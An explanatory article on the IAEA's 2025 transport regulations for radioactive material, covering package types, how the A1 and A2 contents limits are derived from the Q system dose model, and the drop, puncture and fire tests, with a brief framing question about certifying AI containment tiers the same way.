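# Radioactive transport packages, the A1 and A2 contents limits, and whether AI containment could be certified the same way

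## How radioactive material is matched to a package

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes the rules for transporting radioactive material by road, rail, sea and air. The current text is *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), known as SSR-6 (Rev. 2). The rules divide packages into types, each with its own fixed tests. Every radionuclide (an unstable variety of an element, such as caesium-137) has two numbers, A1 and A2, which determine how much of it may travel in each type of package.

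The scheme's appeal is that engineers can, to some extent, test a package without knowing exactly what it will carry. Every Type A package has the same generic limit, but the certificate for a Type B package names the contents it may hold. This raises a similar question for artificial intelligence (AI). Could a containment tier, meaning a fixed set of safeguards specified and tested without reference to a particular model, be certified before anyone knows which model it will hold?

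### Activity, dose and what a package has to do

Activity is the number of radioactive decays per second in a quantity of material. Its unit is the becquerel (Bq), which is one decay per second. Because the becquerel is so small, transport limits are usually given in terabecquerels (TBq). One TBq is 10¹² decays per second.

Activity measures the quantity of radioactive material, but the harm it can do also depends on what kind of radiation it emits, how close a person stands and for how long, and whether the material gets into the body. Dose, the measure of that harm, is the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for how damaging that kind of radiation is and which organs it reaches. Its unit is the sievert, and most everyday figures are in millisieverts (mSv) or microsieverts (µSv). To set how far packages must be kept from people, the IAEA uses a criterion of 1 mSv in a year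 for places where the public has regular access and 5 mSv in a year for regularly occupied working areas.

A radioactive load can hurt people in two main ways, and the package has a separate defence against each. Penetrating radiation, mainly gamma rays, passes through the walls of an intact package and reaches people nearby. Shielding, such as lead or steel, reduces it. The material can also escape, and people can then breathe it in or carry it on their skin. The containment system, the parts of the package that keep the material inside, is meant to prevent this. Plutonium-239 needs almost no shielding because a sheet of paper stops its alpha particles, but it still needs containment because a speck of it in the lungs is dangerous. The IAEA also aims to prevent damage from the heat that some contents give off and to prevent a nuclear chain reaction in fissile material (certain uranium and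 plutonium isotopes). Fissile loads have extra rules and mostly need a regulator's approval whatever the package type.

Much the same limits on external radiation apply to every package type above the excepted package. Unless a single consignor has sole use of the vehicle, the dose rate may not exceed 2 mSv per hour at any point on the surface or 0.1 mSv per hour at one metre. A Type B package must therefore meet the same dose-rate limits as a Type A package, even if it holds thousands of times the activity. The package type mainly determines how much material could escape in an accident and how severe the accident would have to be to release it.

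### Who does what

Under its Statute, the IAEA's standards bind only its own operations and those it assists, so it cannot order a haulier to follow them. States make the rules binding by writing them into national law, and international conventions bind the countries that join them. Consignors shipping by sea, for example, follow the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, and other modes of transport have equivalent codes.

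The consignor, the person or organisation that prepares the load, does most of the daily work. The consignor has to know which radionuclides are present, their activity, and the material's physical and chemical form. This information determines the package type and the four-digit United Nations (UN) number that identifies the goods. The consignor then marks and labels the package and signs a declaration that the contents are "fully and accurately described". A carrier may not accept the load without the transport document or its electronic equivalent.

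The competent authority, the national regulator, must ensure that people follow the rules and must approve some package designs before use. Excepted, industrial and Type A packages need no such approval if their contents are not fissile, but the manufacturer or consignor must be ready to demonstrate compliance if the authority asks. This fits the IAEA's starting principle that the prime responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the activity that creates the risk. It also means that officials may not notice a consignor's classification error for a long time.

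### The 2025 Edition and the older ones

The IAEA published the 2025 Edition in December 2025, after a review that began on 5 November 2021. Its call for changes to the 2018 Edition drew over 300 proposals, according to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note* on the draft. In its *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body that took part in the review, lists numerous new A1 and A2 values among the main changes. Pierre Malésys, a consultant to WNTI, writes there that the IAEA accepted a significant number of WNTI's proposals, and accepted none of the proposals from states or international organisations that WNTI had thought were inappropriate.

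A new edition changes the law only once countries and the bodies that run the codes for sea, air, road and rail adopt it into their own rules, which they do at their own pace. In the United States, Giantelli (2025) briefed state regulators on the proposed values four months before publication, in *Introduction to the International Atomic Energy Agency's “Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material”*, a set of slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That briefing did not make the values law. Consignors have to check which edition legally applies to each journey, and certificates of approval must list the edition for the same reason.

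Even where the 2025 Edition applies, packages that satisfy earlier editions may, on certain conditions, keep using the activity limits of the 2018 Edition until 31 December 2035. Two sets of A1 and A2 values can therefore lawfully be in use at once for about a decade, and a load close to a limit may be within it under one set and over it under the other. The IAEA was still preparing the advisory guide to the 2025 Edition when the regulations came out. All figures below are from the 2025 Edition.

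### The ladder of package types

The IAEA uses what it calls a graded approach, in which packages for more hazardous contents have to survive tougher conditions. It distinguishes between routine transport (in which nothing goes wrong), normal transport (which includes minor mishaps) and accidents.

| Package | Most activity it may hold | What the design must withstand | Approval of the design (non-fissile contents) |
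|---|---|---|---|
| Excepted | A small fraction of A1 or A2 for most materials | Routine transport | None |
| Industrial | Limits mainly by concentration or surface contamination | Routine transport, or minor mishaps for the stronger versions | None |
| Type A | A1 in special form, A2 in any other form | Minor mishaps and rough handling | None |
| Type B(U) | Whatever the certificate states | Severe accidents | Country where the design originates |
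| Type B(M) | Whatever the certificate states | Severe accidents, with agreed departures from some B(U) requirements | Country of origin and each country the load enters |
| Type C | Whatever the certificate states | Air-crash conditions | Country where the design originates |

Industrial packages carry material in which the activity is spread thinly, such as uranium ore, or solid objects with contamination on their surfaces.

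The way contents limits are set changes between Type A and Type B packages. Up to Type A, anyone who knows the radionuclide and its form can look up the limit in the appendix to the regulations. Above that there is no general limit, and the competent authority sets one in the certificate for each design. A Type A package does not have to survive a severe accident, so the limit on its contents has to limit the harm. A1 and A2 are therefore calculated from how much material could escape from a badly damaged package before someone close by received a serious dose.

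The letters U and M stand for unilateral and multilateral approval. Most Type B(U) designs need approval from only one competent authority. A Type B(M) design does not meet all the B(U) requirements. For example, the designer may have assumed a milder range of temperatures because the package will travel only between particular countries, whose authorities must agree to that assumption. Some Type B(M) packages may also release gas at intervals during the journey, under controls that the authorities accept.

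Type B packages have a general limit on their contents only when they travel by air. On an aircraft, a Type B package may hold up to 3000 A2 of ordinary material or, for special form material, up to 3000 A1 or 100,000 A2, whichever is lower. Larger amounts need a Type C package, unless the material hardly disperses even in severe tests, in which case the Type B certificate sets the limit. Few loads come near these amounts. For caesium-137 powder, 3000 A2 is 1800 TBq.

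### Limits for excepted packages

For the lowest package category, the IAEA sets contents limits as fractions of A1 and A2 that depend on the kind of material.

| Contents | Each instrument or article | Package of instruments or articles | Package of other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, special form | 10⁻² A1 | A1 | 10⁻³ A1 |
| Solid, other form | 10⁻² A2 | A2 | 10⁻³ A2 |
| Liquid | 10⁻³ A2 | 10⁻¹ A2 | 10⁻⁴ A2 |
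| Tritium gas | 2 × 10⁻² A2 | 2 × 10⁻¹ A2 | 2 × 10⁻² A2 |
| Other gas, special form | 10⁻³ A1 | 10⁻² A1 | 10⁻³ A1 |
| Other gas, other form | 10⁻³ A2 | 10⁻² A2 | 10⁻³ A2 |

The last column covers simple contents, such as a vial of powder or a bottle of solution. The limit is one-thousandth of A2 for an ordinary solid and one ten-thousandth of A2 for a liquid. The lower limit for liquids makes sense because they can leak.

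A package of instruments with solid sources built into them may hold a full A2, as much as a Type A package, provided that no single instrument holds more than a hundredth of A2. This is apparently because many small, separately enclosed sources are unlikely to spill all at once. Inactive parts must completely enclose the radioactive material in each instrument, and a container that only holds the material does not count as an instrument. The dose rate 10 cm from any unpackaged instrument may not exceed 0.1 mSv per hour. For packages sent by post, the limit on the total per package is a tenth of the figure in the table.

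The dose rate at any point on the surface of an excepted package also may not exceed 5 µSv per hour. At that rate, someone would have to stay against the package for 200 hours to receive 1 mSv, the yearly criterion for the public. Because these limits are low, the packaging does not have to pass a drop test. It only has to hold its contents in routine transport and meet some general requirements, such as having closures that do not shake loose.

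Some material has too little radioactivity to need even an excepted package. Material counts as radioactive for transport only if both its activity per gram and the total activity in the consignment exceed set values. For caesium-137, these are 10 Bq per gram and 10,000 Bq.

### Special form

A1 and A2 differ because the same activity is less dangerous when the material cannot spread. Such material is called special form, and it is either an indispersible solid or a sealed capsule containing radioactive material. The capsule must be impossible to open without destroying it. The solid or capsule must measure at least 5 mm in one dimension, presumably so that people do not lose it or swallow it without noticing, and it must pass its own impact, heat and leaching tests. The 2025 Edition added a requirement that the design take ageing into account.

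A capsule that qualifies as special form can count as part of the containment system, so containment depends less on the package around it. A Type A package for special form material does not need approval of its design, but the capsule's design must be approved by the competent authority of the country where that design originates.

How much a capsule raises the contents limit depends on the radionuclide. For cobalt-60, A1 and A2 are both 0.4 TBq, so a capsule does not raise the limit. Cobalt-60 is a strong gamma emitter, and the danger is its direct radiation, which a capsule wall does little to stop. Plutonium-239 has an A1 of 40 TBq and an A2 of 0.001 TBq, so a Type A package may hold 40,000 times as much of it in special form.

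### Caesium-137 on the ladder

Caesium-137, which has been used in industrial gauges and radiotherapy, falls between those two. Both its gamma rays and the risk of inhaling it matter. Its A1 is 2 TBq and its A2 is 0.5 TBq. Those values already include the short-lived barium-137m it decays into, so the consignor counts only the caesium.

A load of caesium powder with an activity of 0.2 GBq (gigabecquerels, each a thousandth of a TBq) can travel in an excepted package under UN 2910. Powder is not special form, so A2 applies, and the limit for an excepted package is a thousandth of 0.5 TBq, or 0.5 GBq. If the same caesium is dissolved in water, the limit falls to 0.05 GBq and the bottle has to travel in a Type A package.

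The activity limit is easier to meet than the surface dose rate limit, which is 5 µSv per hour for an excepted package. Unshielded, 0.2 GBq of caesium-137 gives a dose rate of between 1 and 2 mSv per hour at 10 cm, a few hundred times that limit. Reducing it to 5 µSv per hour takes about 5 cm of lead. Consignors may use a stronger package type than the contents require, so one who does not want to ship that much lead can choose a Type A package, whose ordinary surface limit is 400 times higher.

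A thousand times more powder, 0.2 TBq, is far above the excepted limit and well under A2, so it goes in a Type A package as UN 2915. Nobody outside the consignor's organisation has to approve the choice.

A consignor with 5 TBq of caesium-137 powder needs a Type B package because the activity exceeds A2. The shipment usually travels as UN 2916, the number for Type B(U) packages. The package's certificate must cover caesium-137 in that form and in at least that amount. Sealing the powder in a capsule would not make a Type A package sufficient, because 5 TBq also exceeds A1.

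The package type for caesium-137 depends on the material's form when the amount is above 0.5 TBq and up to 2 TBq. A 1 TBq load of powder is twice A2, so it needs a Type B package. The same activity in a capsule that qualifies as special form is half of A1, so it can travel in a Type A package under UN 3332.

A shipper can also get 1 TBq of powder into Type A by splitting it into two packages of 0.5 TBq each. The limits apply to each package, and the number of Type A packages on a vehicle is limited mainly by their total external dose rate, not their total activity. This is defensible if accidents seldom break open several packages together, but the limit on a single package can't show whether that assumption is right.

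For a mixture of known radionuclides, the consignor divides the activity of each by its A1 or A2 limit and may use a Type A package if the results add up to no more than 1.

When the consignor does not know exactly what is in a load, the IAEA's default values apply. If the contents are known to emit only beta or gamma radiation, A2 is 0.001 TBq. If no relevant data are available, A2 is 0.00008 TBq, about 6,000 times lower than for a powder known to be caesium-137. For a radionuclide missing from the appendix, the consignor can seek multilateral approval for a specially calculated value or use the defaults without approval. An unidentified load can therefore travel in a generic package, but only in very small amounts.

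## How the A1 and A2 limits are calculated

The A1 and A2 values, which determine the type of package a load needs, come from a dose model called the Q system, with Q for quantity. The model assumes a severe accident that wrecks a Type A package while a person stands a metre away. The person stays for 30 minutes, either beside the bare source or in a confined space of 300 m³ where some of the contents are airborne. For each radionuclide, the model gives the largest activity the package could have held without that person receiving more than a fixed dose.

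*Update of the Q system to derive the A1/A2 basic values* (Louis, 2024) describes the whole model. Baptiste Louis, of the French radiation protection institute IRSN, wrote it for an international working group that reviewed the Q system for the IAEA's transport committee and recalculated every limit.

The fixed dose is 50 mSv of effective dose, which weighs the harm over the whole body, or 500 mSv to the skin alone, whichever the person would reach first. When IAEA experts devised the system, 50 mSv was the most a radiation worker could receive in a year. They accepted the same figure for members of the public near a crash because they judged that a person would be exposed this way at most once in a lifetime. That is fifty times the 1 mSv a year that the IAEA uses for places open to the public. The working group kept the figure, which falls within the 20 to 100 mSv that the International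 Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the source of most of the model's dose data, considers for emergencies. The model always assumes an adult, as the group rejected separate figures for children as too conservative. That choice is easier to defend for a freight depot than for a high street, where children are more likely to be nearby.

### Five ways to receive a dose

| Value | Route | Assumptions | Dose limit |
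|---|---|---|---|
| QA | Gamma and X-rays from outside the body | Source 1 m away for 30 minutes | 50 mSv effective |
| QB | Beta radiation from outside the body | Source 1 m away for 30 minutes, behind a thin layer of steel | 500 mSv to the skin |
| QC | Breathing in the contents | Person inhales a millionth of the contents | 50 mSv effective |
| QD | Contents on the skin, or swallowed from the hands | Person handles debris without gloves and washes after 5 hours | 500 mSv to the skin, or 50 mSv effective |
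| QE | Standing in a cloud of noble gas | All the gas escapes into a 300 m³ room | 50 mSv effective, or 500 mSv to the skin |

Each Q value is an activity in TBq. A1 is the lower of QA and QB, because special form material can only irradiate people from outside. A2 is the lowest of all the Q values, so it never exceeds A1. Q values have two significant figures, but A values are rounded to one, so Q values of 1.4 and 1.6 TBq become limits of 1 and 2 TBq.

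### Radiation from outside: caesium-137

For external radiation the sum is a single division:

Q = dose limit ÷ (dose rate per becquerel at 1 m × time)

QA is the activity that produces 0.1 Sv per hour at one metre, because that rate reaches the dose limit of 0.05 Sv in half an hour.

Caesium-137 emits almost no gamma rays of its own. About 94% of its decays produce barium-137m, which has a half-life of 2.55 minutes and emits the gamma ray that makes caesium sources dangerous at a distance. Louis gives QA as 1,620 TBq for pure caesium-137 and 1.8 TBq for pure barium-137m. Solving the formula for dose rate gives 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ Sv per hour for each becquerel, respectively.

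In a source more than an hour or so old, every becquerel of caesium is accompanied by 0.94 Bq of barium. The dose rate per becquerel of caesium is therefore 0.94 × 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the barium plus 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ from the caesium itself, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ Sv per hour. The barium supplies more than 99.8% of it. Half an hour of exposure gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ Sv. Dividing 0.05 Sv by this gives 1.9 × 10¹² Bq, or 1.9 TBq, which rounds to the A1 of 2 TBq.

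The barium counts towards the caesium limit because of the 10-day rule. If a decay product has a half-life shorter than 10 days and shorter than its parent's, the entry for the parent already includes it and the consignor ignores it. The working group found a flaw in this rule. Yttrium-90 is a decay product of strontium-90, but laboratories can also make it separately. A consignor who ships strontium with extra yttrium in the same package may leave the yttrium out of the sum, because the rule treats all of it as a product of the strontium. The group offered to publish values without decay products. These would be more accurate, but every consignor would then have to work out when during the journey the load is most hazardous.

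QB comes from the same formula, with a dose of 500 mSv to the skin. Beta particles are electrons, and a thin sheet of metal stops many of them, so QB depends on how much metal the modellers assume is between the source and the person. For caesium-137, QB is 8.3 TBq and has no effect on the limit.

### Material that escapes: plutonium-239 and the rest

For inhalation the formula needs no clock, because the half hour is already inside the estimate of how much the person breathes in:

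QC = 50 mSv ÷ (10⁻⁶ × dose per becquerel inhaled)

The factor of 10⁻⁶ matters most in this part of the model. *Review of Methodologies to Calculate A1 and A2 Values, and Exemption Values* (Jones, Cabianca and colleagues, 2011), a study for the UK Department for Transport, explains that the factor comes from two IAEA estimates. Between a thousandth and a hundredth of the contents would escape into the air, and a person nearby would inhale between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of what escaped.

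The second estimate is easy to check for a room. If a becquerel escapes into 300 m³ of air and the ventilation changes the air four times an hour, the average concentration over the first half hour is 0.00144 Bq per cubic metre. Someone breathing 1.2 m³ an hour inhales 0.6 m³ in that time, which contains about 9 × 10⁻⁴ of the release, close to the top of the IAEA's range. Multiplying the two ranges gives an intake between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ of the contents, and 10⁻⁶ is the middle of that range.

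For plutonium-239, an alpha emitter, each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ Sv, counted over the decades the plutonium stays in the body. Multiplying this by 10⁻⁶, the fraction of the contents inhaled in the model, gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ Sv for each becquerel in the package. Dividing 0.05 Sv by that gives 10⁹ Bq, or 0.001 TBq, which is the A2 for plutonium-239. This is about 0.4 g of plutonium, of which the person in the model inhales less than half a microgram.

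For QD, the modellers spread 1% of the contents evenly over a square metre and put a tenth of that contamination level on the hands of someone who picks up the debris. Each square metre of skin would then carry a thousandth of the package's activity:

QD = 500 mSv ÷ (10⁻³ per m² × skin dose rate per unit of contamination × 5 hours)

The person may also swallow whatever is on 10 cm² of skin over the following day, again a millionth of the contents. Before the recent revision, the IAEA assumed that swallowing never mattered more than breathing and left it out of the calculation. The working group included it and found that swallowing mattered more for 70 radionuclides. Some other route still set A2 for all of these except iodine-125 and iodine-129.

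QE covers noble gases, which the body does not absorb. The whole contents escape into the 300 m³ room, and the dose comes from standing in the cloud. It would take 89 TBq of krypton-85 to reach the whole-body limit but only 18 TBq to reach the skin limit, so its A2 is 20 TBq.

The table gives the working group's values in TBq for six radionuclides. QB is the value for the skin, and QD is the lower of the values for skin and swallowing.

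| Radionuclide | QA | QB | QC | QD | QE | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.44 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 1.1 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Strontium-90 | 6.4 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Caesium-137 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 0.52 | 0.69 | – | 2 | 0.5 |
| Iodine-129 | 490 | 910 | 0.78 | 0.53 | – | 40 | 0.5 |
| Plutonium-239 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.0011 | 0.42 | – | 40 | 0.001 |
| Krypton-85 | 330 | 1,500 | – | – | 18 | 40 | 20 |

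Beta radiation determines strontium-90's A1, and inhalation determines its A2. In the last three rows, A1 is 40 TBq, far below the calculated values, because the IAEA caps every limit at 40 TBq.

Some material is so weakly radioactive that its limit is "unlimited". This assumes that nobody at an accident would breathe in more than about 10 mg of dust. If 10 mg of the material holds less than a millionth of QC, the dose from breathing it in cannot reach 50 mSv, however much is in the package. Natural uranium and natural thorium are in this class. The Q system's documents give no reason for the 10 mg figure. The working group's best guess is that it goes back to 1961, when the IAEA imagined an "extremely dusty atmosphere" with 10 mg in each cubic metre.

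In principle, one A2 of any radionuclide does about as much harm as one A2 of any other. The IAEA relies on this equivalence when it uses A2 in the limits for air freight and for leakage from Type B packages, as well as in the Type A limit.

### From three groups to a table of numbers

The IAEA's first transport regulations, in 1961, sorted radionuclides into three groups by radiotoxicity, which measures the harm they do inside the body. The 1964 edition had eight groups and the 1967 edition seven. None of these groupings accounted for radiation from outside the body. In 1973 the IAEA replaced the groups with the A1/A2 system, which gave each radionuclide its own pair of limits. The Q system, introduced in 1985, added more exposure routes and used newer ICRP recommendations. The IAEA revised its values again in 1996.

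After that the A1 and A2 values did not change for almost 30 years, whereas the two previous sets had lasted 12 and 11 years. The ICRP published new data in the meantime, and people who tried to repeat the old calculations could not always do so. Jones and colleagues could not recreate the published results from the equations that the IAEA's own consultants had given for external radiation, and had to use their own interpolation methods to get within 10%. Louis lists worse faults. Some of the inhalation data disagreed with the ICRP publication they were supposed to come from, and some dose coefficients in the IAEA's guidance looked "calculated backwards" from the Q values they should have produced.

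The working group first met in September 2013, and WNTI attended that meeting. Its members came from safety bodies in France, Germany, Japan and the UK, and later also from the physics laboratory CERN. They included Tiberio Cabianca and Iain Brown, who co-wrote the 2011 study.

The group kept the accident scenario and rebuilt the calculation. It used Monte Carlo codes, programs that follow very large numbers of simulated particles one by one through steel, air and skin. For external radiation the group worked out the dose at one metre from a particle of each type and energy. The dose from any radionuclide is then a weighted sum:

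dose per decay = sum over all emissions of (dose from one particle of that type and energy × number emitted per decay)

Adding a radionuclide now requires only a list of the radiation it emits. Several codes' results for external radiation mostly agreed to within 10%. The old QA included only gamma and X-rays, and the old QB included only beta particles. Both now include every kind of radiation the source emits, including neutrons.

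### What the recalculation changed

The working group's comparison covers 390 existing entries, and counting them line by line gives the totals below. (The two equal figures for rises are a coincidence.)

| Limit | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 137 (35.1%) | 219 (56.2%) | 34 (8.7%) |
| A2 | 137 (35.1%) | 181 (46.4%) | 72 (18.5%) |

More limits rose than fell, but most of the increases were small. Of the 137 increases in A2, 116 were by a factor of two or less, and many were a single step, such as from 0.6 to 0.7 TBq. A few limits rose much more, including both limits for technetium-96m (75-fold) and the A2 for thorium-231 (50-fold). Many of the A1 limits that rose did so because the group now allows for a thin layer of steel in front of gamma sources as well as beta sources. For uranium, WNTI asked for a finer division of the entries by how quickly the lungs absorb each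 compound. The states on the committee agreed, and the change raised A2 for most of the faster-absorbed forms above what the group had first calculated.

Nine A2 values fell by more than a factor of ten, not counting four entries that changed from "unlimited" to a numerical limit. Bismuth-212 fell from 0.6 to 0.001 TBq, lead-212 from 0.2 to 0.0009 TBq, and astatine-211 from 0.5 to 0.004 TBq.

All three have new limits because QD now includes the dose from alpha particles on the skin, which it used to ignore. Most alpha particles stop in the dead outer layer of skin. Those above about 7 MeV reach the living cells 50 to 100 µm down, and some short-lived polonium isotopes further along these decay chains emit them. The Monte Carlo codes gave very different results for alpha particles between 5 and 6.5 MeV, so the group used the highest result in that range. This choice affects no A2 value, because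 inhalation sets a lower limit for the radionuclides concerned.

Doctors are testing lead-212 and astatine-211 against cancer. The old limit allowed a hospital supplier to put 200 GBq (0.2 TBq) of lead-212 in a Type A package. The new limit allows 0.9 GBq, and larger amounts need a Type B package. Louis foresaw this need and suggested a five-year transition so that industry could develop small Type B packages for medical use.

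The recalculation also showed that some published values were wrong even under the old method. For 15 radionuclides whose A1 fell markedly, the group repeated the calculation with the old method, and for seven it could not reproduce the published value. The published A1 for calcium-47 was 3 TBq, but the old method gives 0.7 TBq and the new one 0.8 TBq. For decades, consignors could lawfully put about four times as much special form calcium-47 in a Type A package as they could have under a correctly calculated limit. The IAEA's documentation was not detailed enough for the group to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

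### Which new values the IAEA adopted

The working group could only propose values and left the decision to the transport committee, which would also weigh cost and industrial practice. In its report, the group asked the committee not to adopt only the convenient values, such as those that had gone up.

In the 2025 Edition, the IAEA replaced the old table of limits with a new appendix. Its values for caesium-137, cobalt-60 and plutonium-239 all match the group's proposals, and two of them are new. The A2 for caesium-137 fell from 0.6 to 0.5 TBq, and the A1 for plutonium-239 rose from 10 to 40 TBq. The two default values for poorly identified loads given earlier, 0.001 and 0.00008 TBq, are also the group's new ones. Three of these four changes tightened a limit and one loosened it, so the IAEA did not adopt only the increases. Four matches cannot prove that it adopted the whole list, but they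 fit WNTI's account of numerous new values and would be surprising if the committee had kept the old method.

The IAEA's transition period, which runs to the end of 2035, is twice as long as the group suggested. Both the old and new limits are lawful until then. If the IAEA adopted the group's figure for lead-212, the two limits for that isotope differ by a factor of more than 200.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

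The cap of 40 TBq began as 1,000 curies (37 TBq). Fast electrons give off X-rays when metal slows them down, and in the 1970s nobody could estimate the dose from those X-rays, so the IAEA capped the limits. Jones and colleagues call the cap "fairly arbitrary". The working group's codes now calculate those X-rays, which removes the original reason for the cap, but the group kept it as a precaution. The cap sets A1 for dozens of radionuclides. Since it can only lower a limit, an error in it would mostly cause inconvenience.

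The factor of 10⁴ for alpha emitters protected against a risk that the new method leaves out, that people would inhale the material if a capsule broke. A sealed alpha source gives off very little penetrating radiation, so QA is very large. Because of the inhalation risk, the IAEA capped A1 for these sources at 1,000 times the inhalation limit from 1973. In 1985 it raised the factor to 10,000, partly because special form material had a good transport record, but no calculation supported either number.

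The working group replaced the factor with a full calculation of the external dose, including the dose from neutrons that alpha particles knock out of light elements such as beryllium. This lowered A1 for californium-250 from 20 to 6 TBq. For plutonium-239, the calculation gave 200 TBq, which the cap reduces to 40 TBq.

The 40 TBq limit is 40,000 times the A2 for plutonium-239, up from 10,000 times under the old rule. If the capsule failed and the material escaped as a powder, a bystander would inhale 40,000 times the amount considered tolerable in the model. The justification for the new limit therefore depends on the capsule and its tests, as it mostly did for the old one. 40 TBq is about 17 kg of plutonium-239, and the separate rules for fissile material would normally limit a load to much less than that.

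In 1973 the IAEA judged it reasonable to assume 0.2 mm of steel shielding for strontium-90 sources, and it later applied the same thickness to every beta emitter without documenting why. The working group looked at real sources and found steel that thin only on strontium-90 sources, and only over the window on one face of the capsule. It chose 0.5 mm for every beta emitter. The new value is better supported, but it makes the strontium-90 calculation slightly less cautious. The modellers also apply the steel to loose powder, which has no capsule, so the A2 calculation in effect assumes that debris from the package will shield people from the powder.

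A person at a real accident would be exposed by several routes at once. The IAEA had dismissed this in its guidance on the ground that it mattered for relatively few radionuclides. The working group tested that claim and found that combining the routes would change A2 values significantly, but it still kept them separate.

For caesium-137, the whole-body doses come from external radiation, inhalation and swallowing. Combining them gives a limit of 1/(1/1.9 + 1/0.52 + 1/3.6) = 0.37 TBq, against the official 0.5 TBq. By this calculation, a person standing by a wrecked package that held the full 0.5 TBq would receive nearly 70 mSv. Each of the three routes can contribute at most 50 mSv before rounding, so the total could not go far beyond 150 mSv. Not adding the routes together makes the 50 mSv figure less exact than it looks, but it does not make the limits grossly unsafe.

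The group did not reopen the factor of 10⁻⁶, which it thought well documented. This seems to be the input most likely to matter, since the estimates behind it span a factor of ten in each direction and it sets A2 for about a quarter of the entries. Agreement to within 10% between particle codes does not reduce that uncertainty. The A values are best read as limits of the right order of magnitude for a half-hour exposure in an accident, with a consistent ranking of radionuclides.

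### Loads that nobody has identified

The IAEA's documents also don't explain how the agency set the old default values for unidentified loads. To replace them, the working group calculated limits for all the radionuclides in the ICRP's decay data, more than 1,200, and used the lowest limit in each broad class as the new default. The figures in the table are in TBq.

| What the consignor knows | A1, old and new | A2, old and new | Radionuclide behind the new A2 |
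|---|---|---|---|
| Only beta or gamma emitters are present | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02, 0.001 | Radium-228 |
| Alpha emitters are present, but no neutron emitters | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.00009, 0.0003 | Thorium-229 |
| Neutron emitters are present, or nothing is known | 0.001, 0.004 | 0.00009, 0.00008 | Curium-250 |

The group did not apply the 10-day rule to these values, because a beta emitter can decay into an alpha emitter, which can move the load into a different class. The consignor has to treat parent nuclides and their decay products as a mixture.

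The biggest change is for beta and gamma emitters, whose default A2 is 20 times lower than before. If tests show that a load under this default limit is pure caesium-137 powder, the same package may hold 500 times as much.

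## What the packages are tested against

An excepted package only has to hold its contents in routine transport, so it doesn't have to pass drop, stacking or fire tests. Its materials must not react with the contents, and if it travels by air it must also withstand temperatures from −40 to 55 °C and low cabin pressure.

For stronger packages, the IAEA specifies physical tests with fixed heights, weights, temperatures and times. Apart from a few that depend on the contents, the tests are the same whatever the package will carry. The IAEA's draft advisory guide to the 2018 Edition (IAEA, 2022) gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that the carrier has less to do if safety rests mainly on how the package is designed and prepared. The package can survive a crash even if the driver does not know how dangerous the load is.

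| Hazard | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Drop of 0.3 to 1.2 m, depending on mass | Drop of 9 m | Drop of 9 m, and an impact at 90 m/s |
| Puncture | 6 kg bar falls 1 m onto the package | Package falls 1 m onto a steel bar | Package and a pointed steel probe collide after a 3 m fall |
| Crushing | Stacking load for 24 hours | 500 kg plate falls 9 m, for some light packages only | 500 kg plate falls 9 m |
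| Fire | None | 800 °C for 30 minutes | 800 °C for 60 minutes |
| Water | Spray for 1 hour | 15 m deep for 8 hours | 200 m deep for 1 hour |

Type B and Type C packages must also pass the Type A tests. The weakest kind of industrial package doesn't have to pass any of these tests, the middle kind must pass the drop and stacking tests, and the strongest must pass all four.

### Rough handling: Type A

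The Type A tests simulate the rain and rough handling a package might meet in a depot. Engineers first spray the package with the equivalent of 5 cm of rain in an hour, because cardboard is weaker when wet. They then drop it, put weight on it or strike it while it is still soaked. If they spray all four sides at once, they normally wait two hours for the water to soak in, but if they spray the sides one after another, they do not wait.

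A package under 5 tonnes falls 1.2 m, landing in whichever position does the most damage to the feature under test. The drop height decreases in steps to 0.3 m for packages of 15 tonnes or more, presumably because people move heavy packages with cranes and rarely lift them high. Light fibreboard or wooden boxes also have to survive a 0.3 m drop onto each corner.

In the stacking test, engineers load the package for 24 hours with five times its own maximum mass, or with a pressure of 13 kPa over its top, whichever is greater. A 20 kg box with a 30 cm by 30 cm top has to bear about 120 kg, the load equivalent to that pressure, because five times its mass is only 100 kg. In the penetration test, a 6 kg steel bar with a rounded end falls 1 m onto the weakest part of the package.

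To pass, the package must lose none of its contents, and the highest dose rate on its surface may not rise by more than 20%. The dose-rate limit is meant to detect shielding that has cracked or shifted. If the surface dose rate is below 50 µSv per hour, it may rise by up to 10 µSv per hour instead, so that a package that gives off very little radiation does not fail over a trivial change. Packages for liquids and most gases also undergo a 9 m drop and a longer fall of the bar.

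Engineers may use a new specimen for each of the drop, stacking and penetration tests, as long as they wet it first. A Type A design therefore does not have to withstand stacking after a drop.

### Severe accidents: Type B

The accident tests for a Type B package start with a 9 m drop onto a flat target. Engineers have to choose the angle that would do the most damage, which might be flat on a side or onto the edge of the lid, so they need to work out where the design is weakest.

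In the puncture test, the package falls 1 m onto an upright steel bar 15 cm across, fixed to the target. The impact energy therefore depends on the package's weight, whereas the Type A test always drops a 6 kg bar onto the package. Engineers dropped a full-size F-294, a cobalt-60 package weighing nearly 10 tonnes, onto an upright bar five times. Each impact had about 87 kJ of energy, around 1,500 times that of the Type A bar. The worst one tore through both steel shells of the cylindrical fire shield and left an opening of about 135 cm². The bar was 66 cm tall instead of the standard 20 cm because the IAEA requires a longer bar where it would do more damage.

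In the crush test, a 500 kg steel plate falls 9 m onto the package. This test replaces the 9 m drop for packages of up to 500 kg that are no denser than water and hold more than 1000 A2 of material that is not in special form. The plate hits with 44 kJ, while a 50 kg package dropped from 9 m hits the ground with only about 4 kJ. In a real crash, heavier cargo could land on a small package in much the same way.

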